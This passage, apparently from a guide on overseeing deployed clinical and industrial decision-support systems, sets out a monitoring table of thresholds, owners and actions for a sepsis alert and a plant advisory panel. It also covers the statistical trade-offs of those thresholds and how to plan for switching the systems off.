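Before switching a system on, the hospital or plant should write down what it will monitor, which result requires action, who must act and by when. For the two running examples, part of the list might look like this:

| Event | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory data stop reaching the sepsis alert | 60 minutes | On-call IT engineer | Show staff that the alert is off; nurses use the manual checklist |
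| The number of sepsis alerts changes | 30% above or below normal for two weeks | Data team | Find the cause within two working days |
| The alert misses too many cases | Fewer than 75 caught among the last 100 septic patients | Clinical safety officer | Investigate within a week; withdraw the alert if the next 50 confirm the fall |
| The alert may have contributed to a death | One case | Senior doctor on duty | Suspend the alert if other patients could face the same fault |
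| The plant changes its catalyst | Any change | Process engineer | Stop definite diagnoses of affected faults until tests are complete |
| The panel recommends an action that could endanger people | One case | Shift supervisor | Switch the panel off and preserve the records |
| A supplier announces a new model | Any change | Named system owner | Keep the old version until the new one passes |

Each threshold involves a trade-off. If the alert's true sensitivity is 80%, it will still catch fewer than 75 cases by chance in about 9% of groups of 100. If its sensitivity has fallen to 71%, the rule will detect the fall almost four times in five. A stricter limit would detect more real falls but also give the safety officer more false alarms to investigate. This rule therefore starts an investigation, whereas a single dangerous recommendation in the plant is enough to switch off the panel.

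The owner should be a named person with a deputy, because a committee can't respond in the middle of the night. The shift supervisor and the senior doctor need the authority to suspend the system without asking the supplier or a manager. Turning it back on should require a second person and a test showing that the fault is gone.

Withdrawing the system creates risks if staff have come to depend on it. When the hospital switches off the sepsis alert, it might add an extra round of observations on the wards and tell every shift why. The plant may need another operator in the control room. When staff practise working without the advice, the organisation should measure how long everyone takes to learn that it has stopped, including at night.
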